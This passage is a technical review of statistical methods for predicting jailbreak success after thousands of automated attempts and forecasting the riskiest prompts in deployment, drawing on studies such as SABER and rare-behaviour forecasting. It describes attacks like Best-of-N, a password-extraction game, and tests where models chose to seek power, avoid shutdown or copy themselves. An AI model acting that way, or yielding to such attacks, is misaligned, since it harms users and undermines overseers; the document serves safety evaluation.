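Even a low false positive rate (FPR) can make an attack look successful if the attack produces many answers and counts as a success when the judge flags any of them. With an FPR of 1%, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the judge's mistakes are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusts for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which makes up to 10,000 attempts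 at each request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest adjusted rate.

The safest remedy for a changed judge is to have people label a random sample of the attacked answers, which restores the guarantee of prediction-powered inference. If failures are rare, labelling the flagged answers is more efficient. In the example with 100,000 answers, people would read about 1,089 flagged ones and find about 90 failures. The resulting rate of 0.09% has a standard error of about 0.01 points, a tenth of the standard error from labelling 1,000 answers at random. However, this rate leaves out the 10 or so failures that the judge missed among the 98,911 unflagged answers. People would have to read roughly 10,000 of those answers to find one failure.

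## Predicting jailbreak success after thousands of attempts

A jailbreak is an attempt that gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. An attacker can automate thousands of attempts at the same request, varying each at random, and needs only one to work. The failure rate on single attempts therefore poorly predicts whether a model will resist a persistent attacker.

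The usual measure is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer in at least one of N attempts. If attempts at a request are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. ASR@N is the average of this chance over the requests. Capability researchers use the same formula for pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries, so a method for estimating one also works for the other.

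Measuring ASR@1,000 directly on 159 requests takes 159,000 attempts, and a judge has to label every answer. Several research groups have therefore tried to predict ASR@1,000 from 100 or fewer attempts per request.

### Why the raw rates underestimate the risk

If a tester makes n attempts at a request and k of them succeed, the simplest prediction puts the raw rate k/n into the formula in place of p. When k is zero, this raw plug-in estimate gives zero risk at every N. But a request with a true success probability of 0.1% per attempt has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

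A request with one success in 100 attempts has a raw rate of 1%, and the formula then gives an almost certain chance of success within 1,000 attempts. The plug-in estimate of ASR@1,000 is therefore almost equal to the observed ASR@100, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the first 100 attempts.

When N is no larger than n, the tester can avoid the problem without a fitted model. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses an estimator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 for tests of code generation:

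1 − C(n − k, N)/C(n, N)

Here C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N of the n attempts. The formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success, and its average over repeated tests equals the true value. The plug-in estimate is too low on average even when N is at most n, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The unbiased formula is undefined when N exceeds n, and any prediction there needs an assumption about the requests that have not yet been jailbroken.

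### The Beta model

ASR@N depends on how success probabilities vary between requests. If every request had a success probability of 9.1%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 61% of requests, and at least one of 100 attempts on nearly all of them. If 9.1% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, ASR@N would stay at 9.1% however many attempts were made.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, the same family that testers use as a prior for smoothing. They call their method SABER. Its formula takes three steps:

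1. A request with success probability p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that survive, 1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)], where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.
3. When N is large, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average success probability is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%. The ratio of gamma functions is 1.69 and 1,000^(−0.4) is 0.063, so all 1,000 attempts fail for about 11% of requests, and ASR@1,000 is about 89%. The table compares this with a case in which every request has the same 9.1% probability.

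| Attempts per request | ASR@N, Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N, equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 100% |

The Beta curve rises more slowly because attempts succeed on the easier requests first, leaving the harder ones. After i failed attempts at a request, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + i). In this example, that chance falls from 9.1% at the start to 0.4% after 100 failures.

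The parameter α sets how fast ASR@N approaches 100%. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests not yet jailbroken by 10^(−α), which is 0.40 when α is 0.4 and 0.69 when α is 0.16. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that risk grows slowly with N when α is small, although at one point they describe a small α as a sign that risk grows quickly.

### Estimating α and β

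A tester could calculate k/n for each request and fit a Beta distribution to those rates. But that would treat noisy rates as exact, and the calculation fails when a rate is zero. Feng and colleagues instead fit the counts themselves. Under the Beta model, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β)/B(α, β), with B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b)

This is the beta-binomial distribution. The fitted α and β are the values that make the counts for all the requests, taken together, most probable.

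Under a beta-binomial model with α = 0.4 and β = 4, 26% of requests are expected to have no successful jailbreaks in 100 attempts. For each of these requests, the estimated chance of at least one success in the next 900 attempts is 60%, while the raw plug-in estimate is zero.

The version of SABER that usually did best, called the anchored version, starts from the observed ASR@n and uses the model only to go further:

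ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

If jailbreaks have succeeded on 74% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted rate after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.26 × 10^−0.4, or about 90%. The formula doesn't use β. Anchoring the prediction to the rate measured at 100 attempts corrects some of the error when the Beta distribution fits the data badly.

Adding requests usually improves the estimates more than adding attempts at each one. In a simulation with 159 requests, α = 0.4 and β = 4, the estimates of α and β from 50 attempts per request were almost as precise as those from 1,000. When the total was fixed at 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

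### SABER's accuracy

To test the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench. They used three automated attacks against two target models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the answers with two judges, giving 12 combinations. They then predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 random attempts per request and repeated this five times. The anchored estimate had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the raw plug-in estimate.

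The table gives the results, in percent, for one of the judges, GPT-4.1-mini with written grading instructions.

| Attack | Target | Measured ASR@1,000 | Raw plug-in | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.2 | 58.9 | 70.0 |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| Best-of-N | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6 | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| Best-of-N | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.0 | 65.4 | 88.9 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 98.4 | 90.3 | 97.9 |
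| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 92.7 | 73.3 | 90.6 |

The raw estimate was too low in 11 of the 12 combinations and exact in the other, where every request had already succeeded. SABER's estimate was also too low in nine of the 12, by up to 6 points. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate but have not explained why. In a safety test, underestimating jailbreak success is more dangerous than overestimating it.

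The experiment also shows that ranking attacks by single-attempt success rates can be misleading. With the other judge, a classifier made for HarmBench, ADV-LLM beat Best-of-N against GPT-4.1-mini on a single attempt. Best-of-N was ahead by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

A tester can also solve the formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR. In the three cases that Feng and colleagues report, reaching 95% took 484, 320 and 223 attempts, and SABER's predictions from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197. These numbers were close to the number of attempts already made. Larger extrapolations are much less certain because the required number of attempts depends on the power 1/α. In the example with α = 0.4 and an ASR@100 of 74%, reaching 95% takes about 6,400 attempts. With 159 requests and 100 attempts at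 each, the standard error of α is about 0.05. Changing α by one standard error, to 0.35 or 0.45, would change the required number of attempts to 11,600 or 4,000, but the predicted ASR@1,000 would stay between 88% and 91%.

Feng and colleagues' confidence interval for the anchored estimate accounts for error in α but treats the observed ASR@n as exact, so it is too narrow if the tester wants to know about similar requests outside the benchmark.

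On reasoning benchmarks, too, the advantage of a fitted model comes from extrapolation. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of up to four Beta distributions to 104 sets of results, each with 80 recorded attempts per question. They estimated the average of pass@1 through pass@k. On one collection of competition mathematics problems, when k was larger than the number of attempts used, the mean error was 2.2 percentage points for the mixture and 3.2 for the raw plug-in. When k was no larger, the mean error was 1.5 points for the mixture and 0.8 for the plug-in. In that range, the unbiased formula did better than the mixture on every collection, and Tironi and colleagues recommend it whenever there are enough attempts.

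### Straight lines and bins

Before the Beta model, researchers extrapolated the curve of success rates directly. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes and colleagues found that −log(ASR@N) was approximately aN^(−b), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. They fitted the line to small values of N and extended it to larger ones. When ASR@N is near 100%, the Beta formula has almost the same shape, with b equal to α.

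*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why fitting such a line works badly with limited data. Ordinary regression assumes that the points have independent errors of equal size. But the estimates for 10, 20 and 50 attempts come from the same set of attempts, so their errors are correlated, and they also differ in size.

The early part of the curve can also have a different slope from the later part. Suppose most requests succeed quickly and a few take much longer, so that the share that have still failed after N attempts is 0.8/N^0.8 + 0.1/N^0.1. On a log-log plot, a straight line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that this share will be 1.1% after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 5.3%.

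In Kazdan and colleagues' experiments, regression often predicted success rates above 100%. This happened because the version they tested fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k itself. The 2024 formula can't predict rates above 100%, but it shares the other problems.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* fitted a Beta-type distribution to the success probabilities, which was a step toward the current method. It sorted the raw rates into bins and fitted the number of requests in each bin, which avoided the difficulty with rates of zero. Kazdan and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated problems whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 100 attempts at each. The fitted distribution contained too many hard problems, which makes predictions for large k too low. However, the binned method was designed to estimate the slope of the curve, and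 Kazdan and colleagues had extended it to make predictions.

### Concentrating attempts on the hardest prompts

Kazdan and colleagues use the same beta-binomial fit as SABER but change how the tester allocates attempts. Each new attempt goes to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the prompt with the fewest attempts. This focuses testing on the hardest prompts, because pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on them. Whether a prompt has a success probability of 25% or 75% hardly matters, since at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed either way.

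Kazdan and colleagues support the rule by calculating how a tester who knew each prompt's success probability, p, would best divide the attempts. For the raw plug-in estimate of pass@k, a prompt's ideal share is proportional to √[p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)], which is highest at p = 1/(2k). A tester predicting pass@1,000 should therefore concentrate on prompts that succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. They conjecture, but have not proved, that concentrating attempts on hard prompts can also reduce the variance of predictions from the Beta fit. The fit remains valid when prompts receive different numbers of attempts, because the rule chooses each prompt using only results the tester has already seen.

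They checked predictions for 10 to 1,000 attempts against 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 prompts from a mathematics benchmark, a coding benchmark and AdvBench. Their method's predictions were the closest to the measured values across models and benchmarks, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. They could not easily separate the benefit of the sampling rule from that of the better fit. In simulations, the rule helped most when a few prompts were very hard and the rest were easy, and helped little when most prompts were hard. A well-defended chatbot is closer to the second case. If it refuses nearly every attempt, almost all the prompts are tied, so the rule spreads attempts evenly among them.

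### Requests that never succeed

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. A real system may block some requests every time, for example with a filter that rejects a fixed list of topics. If 30% of requests never succeed, ASR@N can't exceed 70%, however many attempts the attacker makes.

The error can be large at ordinary values of N. Suppose 30% of requests never succeed, the other 70% each succeed on 30% of attempts, and the tester tries each request 100 times. The true ASR@1,000 is 70%, and the raw plug-in estimate is right. A single Beta distribution fitted to a large set of such requests (α ≈ 0.45, β ≈ 2.0) predicts 94%, and the anchored version predicts 89%.

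Feng and colleagues suggest adding a parameter π for the share of requests that never succeed:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π)(1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α))

In 2026, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues tried several priors on three coding benchmarks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. Allowing for tasks with no chance of success was particularly informative where many tasks had success rates near zero.

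A tester can sometimes detect the problem by comparing the fitted model with the results it was fitted to. In the example above, the Beta fit implies an ASR@100 of 84%, but the observed figure is 70%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a two-peaked distribution of success rates that one Beta could not represent, and discarded its forecast for 1,000 attempts because the fit missed the measured rate at 100. On the SABER data, the Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures to borderline results or to too many requests with rates near 0 or 1.

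Passing such a test doesn't show that the forecast is right. A request with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 74% chance of failing all of 100 attempts but only a 5% chance of failing all of 1,000. After 100 failures, a tester can hardly distinguish it from a request that never succeeds, and any estimate of π from those results depends heavily on the assumed shape of the Beta distribution. The only direct evidence comes from more attempts at the requests that have not yet succeeded. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the problems were impossible. They found that giving every problem the same number of attempts left the prediction too high, while concentrating attempts on the hardest problems corrected it quickly.

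Judge errors can completely hide the ceiling on jailbreak success. Over thousands of attempts, even a judge that rarely mislabels failures can record a success for a request that never succeeds.

### Other shapes for the hardest requests

Even if every request can succeed eventually, the success rates of the hardest ones may not follow a Beta distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that attack success does not follow a clean power law, and describes the variation in success rates between prompts with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve.

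The two distribution shapes can match on the observed attempts but predict different ASRs at higher numbers of attempts. The next table compares a log-normal distribution, with a median success rate of 1% and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, to a Beta distribution chosen to have the same ASR at 10 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts per request | Log-normal | Matching Beta |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% |
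| 100 | 58% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 90% |

A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with extremely low success rates than a Beta, so fewer requests remain unbroken after a long attack. If real success rates are closer to log-normal, a Beta fit will usually predict too low an ASR at large N. This could be one reason why SABER's errors were mostly underestimates, though Feng and colleagues did not test it. Requests that never succeed have the opposite effect, pushing the predicted ASR too high, and a tester with 100 attempts per request may not know which effect is larger.

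### What the forecast applies to

The fitted α and β are specific to one attack, target model, judge and set of requests. On GPT-4.1-mini with the HarmBench classifier, Feng and colleagues obtained an α of 0.16 for ADV-LLM, 0.37 for Best-of-N and 0.99 for Jailbreak-R1. Best-of-N succeeded on about 77% of requests after 100 attempts and 93% after 1,000. Extrapolating from the 77% figure to 1,000 attempts gives 84% with ADV-LLM's α and 98% with Jailbreak-R1's. Changing only the judge also changed α for Best-of-N against Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.81 with the HarmBench classifier to 0.54 with the other judge.

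The model therefore predicts the result of more attempts of the same kind, not of a new kind of attack. A developer who retrains the AI or adds a filter needs to collect new data. The model also assumes that each attempt at a request has the same chance of success, so it does not cover attackers who adapt after each refusal. Predicting failures on new prompts requires a model of how risk varies beyond the requests in the test.

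Feng and colleagues left the most heavily defended models of the time out of the SABER study because of the cost. With a better-defended model, all 15,900 attempts in a test of 159 requests could fail. The likelihood would then be highest as the average success probability approaches zero, so the fitted ASR@N would be zero at every N, the same as the raw plug-in estimate. Any higher forecast would have to come from a prior.

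## Forecasting the riskiest prompts in a large deployment

The jailbreak forecasts in the previous section are for repeated attempts at the same requests. A deployed chatbot also receives untested prompts, and some may be far riskier than any in the test. If a developer tests 1,000 prompts, the riskiest of them is probably much less dangerous than the riskiest of the next 100,000 that users send.

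Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to estimate the difference. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested. They measured each prompt's probability of failure instead of recording a single pass or failure. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers and one that fails once in a million will both pass nearly any ordinary test, but the first fails 100 times as often. Differences in these probabilities can show a trend before the tester has seen a single failure.

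### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose the model will receive n prompts in deployment. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the highest failure probability among the n prompts;
- behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%;
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each of the n prompts once.

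With failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk matters most when someone who finds a prompt likely to cause a failure can reuse or share it. Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure across all prompts, matters when a single failure would be a disaster. It can be high even if every prompt is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, the aggregate risk is about 63%.

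All three depend mainly on the few prompts with the highest failure probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate Q(n), the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds, and use it as their forecast of worst-query risk. A test of 1,000 prompts gives direct evidence about Q(100) but not about Q(100,000).

### Extending a line through the ten riskiest prompts

The forecast takes five steps, all with natural logarithms:

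1. Measure the failure probability p of each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%.
3. Rank the scores. The share of all prompts that score at least as high as the i-th highest is roughly i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
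5. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. The forecast probability is then Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The line implies that −log Q(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), which is a power law. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q(n) by the same fraction.

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and the fitted line gives a failure probability of one in a million for the riskiest prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. The probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third in magnitude. Forecasting from this line means assuming that the exponent will keep shrinking by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

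| Number of prompts | Score | Forecast of the highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 (0.2%) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 (1.7%) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 1 in 15 (6.5%) |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. The raw failure rate would be zero, and the rule of three would allow up to about 300 failures in 100,000 uses. The fitted line implies an average of 0.13 failures in 100,000 uses, for an aggregate risk of about 12%. This estimate is much more specific than one based on the raw count, but it depends on ten prompts and an assumption about the shape of the tail.

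Small changes in those ten scores have large effects. If the line put the failure probability of the riskiest prompt in 100 at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, it would be flatter, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. Behaviour frequency is even more sensitive. The forecast share of prompts with a failure probability above 10% would fall from 1 in 2.6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion.

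### Why the tail might be straight

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of a large number of independent draws. Under fairly general conditions, and after suitable rescaling, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three types. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that the maximum is below x is

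exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x, the probability of exceeding x is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β). Its logarithm is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. If the maximum score approaches a Gumbel distribution, the share of individual prompts above a high score falls off in the same way.

Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason to expect the scores to belong to the Gumbel type, which the theorem doesn't show. When developers train a language model for longer, the logarithm of its average loss tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of training, and the loss is itself the negative logarithm of a probability. Searching through more prompts for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the riskiest prompt might fall in a similar way. This analogy gives some support for the line, but the main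 evidence is how well the line predicts.

Ten scores are also far too few to check the assumption. Statisticians describe the shape of a tail with an index that is zero for the Gumbel type, positive for heavier tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. An estimate of the index from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.3, by the standard large-sample formula. In the worked example, if the forecast for 1,000 prompts and the slope of the line at that point are held fixed, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1.7% with an index of zero, 20% with an index of 0.3, and 0.3% with an index of −0.3.

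Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives an example of how a small sample can mislead. Zhou measured the toxicity of single answers, not failure probabilities, for one model with and without noise added to its input. With 2,000 prompts, the estimated tail-shape index differed by 0.28 between the two conditions, and a standard goodness-of-fit test showed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

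The same study gives some indirect support for a Gumbel-type tail. On the original 0-to-1 toxicity scale, the tail index appeared to be around 1, which indicates a very heavy tail. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the estimates for four models were between 0 and −0.18. How close a tail is to straight can therefore depend heavily on the scale, so the choice of the score ψ matters as much as the choice of the line.

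### Accuracy on chemical and biological questions

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to get the answer out of another model. The researchers discarded any prompt that already contained the key term and, for the rest, calculated the probability that the tested model would respond with a specific sentence containing the answer. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

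Each set of prompts was split into tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was then compared with the highest probability in the deployment. The baseline was a normal distribution fitted to all the test scores, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal. This baseline depends mostly on ordinary prompts, while the forecast's line depends only on the ten riskiest.

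The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the line and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. The line was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%, which may matter more for a safety forecast than the difference in average error.

The line's advantage depended on the size of the test. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

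| Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

The simpler fit was slightly better with 100 test prompts and a deployment of 10,000. In a test that small, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, which may not be far enough into the tail for the line to fit. The results for deployments of 90,000 prompts are noisier than the others, because 100,000 prompts are enough for only one deployment of that size per question and model.

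For worst-query risk, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short summary of the research, gives a higher figure of 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error from 1,000 prompts to 90,000 was still 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by a lot. The probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average error was below 2 percentage points for both methods. Many of these forecasts therefore concern whether a very unlikely sentence is a hundred times more or less likely. This is a useful test of the mathematics, but developers rarely face decisions that depend on such differences.

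For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of a key word in the sentence, given the words before it, because this is higher than the probability of the whole sentence. They made forecasts only when prompts above the threshold were so rare that the test was not expected to include one. The line's forecasts were off by 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the log-normal fit's by 3.7. The gap is wider than for worst-query risk because, as in the worked example, a moderate error in the tail causes a very large error in the estimated number of dangerous prompts.

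With 1,000 test prompts, the average errors for aggregate risk were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues simulated these deployments of up to 500,000 prompts by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000. A deployment of 500,000 new prompts would probably contain some riskier ones, so the simulated risks are slightly too low.

The forecasts can also help a tester decide how to search for failures. Jones and colleagues gave a hypothetical tester a fixed budget and a choice between many prompts written by a cheap model and fewer prompts written by an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won most often. When the two options' highest failure probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts in this experiment tended to be slightly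 too high, especially for longer extrapolations.

### Accuracy on misaligned choices

A second set of experiments had no attacker. Developers often give a chatbot a system prompt, which contains standing instructions for a particular job, and some instructions may make bad behaviour more likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Jones and colleagues then gave the model 107 multiple-choice questions, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action. The model failed if it chose the misaligned action, which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere.

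The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned choice was 5 percentage points for the line and 12 for the log-normal fit. The line underestimated this probability in 24% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in about 90%.

Forecasts are more useful when no system prompt in the test made the misaligned answer more likely than the acceptable one, because otherwise a developer would already know about the problem. In those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, a much smaller advantage. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten random questions into one score for each system prompt, the average error was 7 points for the line and 6 for the log-normal fit. They also caution that a model's choices on short synthetic questions may not match what it does in longer tasks.

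### Measuring very small failure probabilities

The method needs accurate failure probabilities for the riskiest test prompts, and estimating these by sampling takes many answers. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers needs about 100,000 answers to produce ten failures. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided sampling by fixing one target sentence, whose probability they could calculate exactly in a single run of the model. But the same dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the total probability of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) criticise this reliance on hand-crafted proxies in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, and found that these estimates, combined with extreme value theory, can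 predict average and worst-case harm on new prompts.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with sampled answers. They took 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where failures were scarce, and counted an answer as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere. For deployments of up to 10,000 prompts, forecasts from the fitted line were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 when they used the highest rate in the test as the forecast. This is the closest they came to comparing the method with a raw rate. When a prompt with a failure probability above 50% appeared only in deployment, the line predicted it 75% of the time.

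These errors are much smaller than those for fixed sentences, partly because the failure probabilities are much higher and so can vary less. Sampling also limits the method. A measured rate of zero has no finite score, so the tester can't fit the line to ten scores if fewer than ten prompts produce any failures.

Noise in the measured rates can also create a tail where none exists. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have the same failure probability of 0.2%, and a tester samples 100 answers to each. On average, about 17 prompts will fail at least twice by chance, so the ten highest measured rates will usually all be at least 2%. The line would then start from rates at least ten times too high and rise from there. A tester can reduce this error by choosing the ten riskiest prompts from one set of answers, then remeasuring their failure probabilities with a new set.

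### Ranking noise and curvature

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the forecast's error comes from when the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They write it as

forecast score − actual highest score = ranking noise + curvature − missing-kind gap + remainder

Ranking noise comes from step 3 of the forecast, which treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score. The true rarity of the highest score varies from test to test. There is a 14% chance that more than one prompt in 500 would score higher, and an 18% chance that fewer than one in 5,000 would. This noise depends on how steeply the scores rise in the tail, but is otherwise the same for every model.

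The noise tends to make the forecast too high. Step 3 places the top scores at less extreme positions than their average positions, so the score rises too quickly as prompts get rarer. Fitting log(share) to the score and then solving for the score raises the forecast further. If the tail is exactly straight and the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected in a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

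A tester can remove this average bias by using different positions for the ranked scores, but most of the random error remains. For one pair of test and deployment sizes, with the deployment about 20 times as large as the test, Schwarzer and Niekum show that no forecast that is based on the ten highest scores and shifts and rescales with them can reduce the mean squared error by much more than half. In the worked example, the forecast for a deployment of 20,000 prompts is 0.4%. With a typical error in either direction, the true highest failure probability would be about 0.007% or about 5%. Errors of this size occur even when the straight-tail assumption holds exactly.

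Curvature error occurs when the tail isn't straight. The forecast is too low if the scores rise faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they level off. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the ranking noise but can increase curvature error, because the fit then includes more ordinary prompts.

### A rare kind of prompt that the test misses

The third part of the error arises when some kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. The ten highest test scores then come only from other kinds of prompt, and the problem can't be detected from the test results.

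Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment for this case. In their password game, a small language model has a system prompt containing a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it. Each prompt is an attempt to extract the password, and the failure probability is the chance that the model's reply begins with it. Most prompts are moderately clever attempts based on templates. An automated search optimised the remaining 0.32% to make the model reveal the password.

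If a kind of prompt makes up a share ε of the distribution, the chance that a test of m prompts misses it and a deployment of n prompts includes it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

The test has 44 prompts and the deployment has 891. If each prompt independently has a 0.32% chance of being optimised, the probability that the test contains no optimised prompts is 87% (0.9968⁴⁴), and the probability that the deployment contains at least one is 94% (1 − 0.9968⁸⁹¹). Both happen about 82% of the time, and the test then provides no data on the most dangerous prompts the forecast is supposed to cover. A test would need about 935 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one optimised prompt, and about 3,100 to include ten on average.

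Larger tests have the same problem with rarer kinds of prompt. The largest sizes that Jones and colleagues used for worst-query risk were a test of 1,000 prompts and a deployment of 90,000. At those sizes, a kind that makes up one prompt in 20,000 would be missing from the test but present in deployment about 94% of the time. For each question, one model wrote all their prompts from one set of instructions, so the prompts may have contained few distinct kinds and were less varied than those of real users.

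Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only the common prompts can forecast the rare-prompt scores. A better curve wouldn't solve this problem. Correcting forecasts based on past errors doesn't help much either, because two tests can give the same forecast even when only one of the deployments contains a dangerous prompt.

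### Forecasts on toxic prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum tested whether the forecasts also fail on prompts that nobody designed to make them fail. They took 85,601 English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive words. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples.

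With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts were worst, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. The smallest factor was for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and the largest was for the 27-billion-parameter one, but the error showed no consistent trend with model size in either family.

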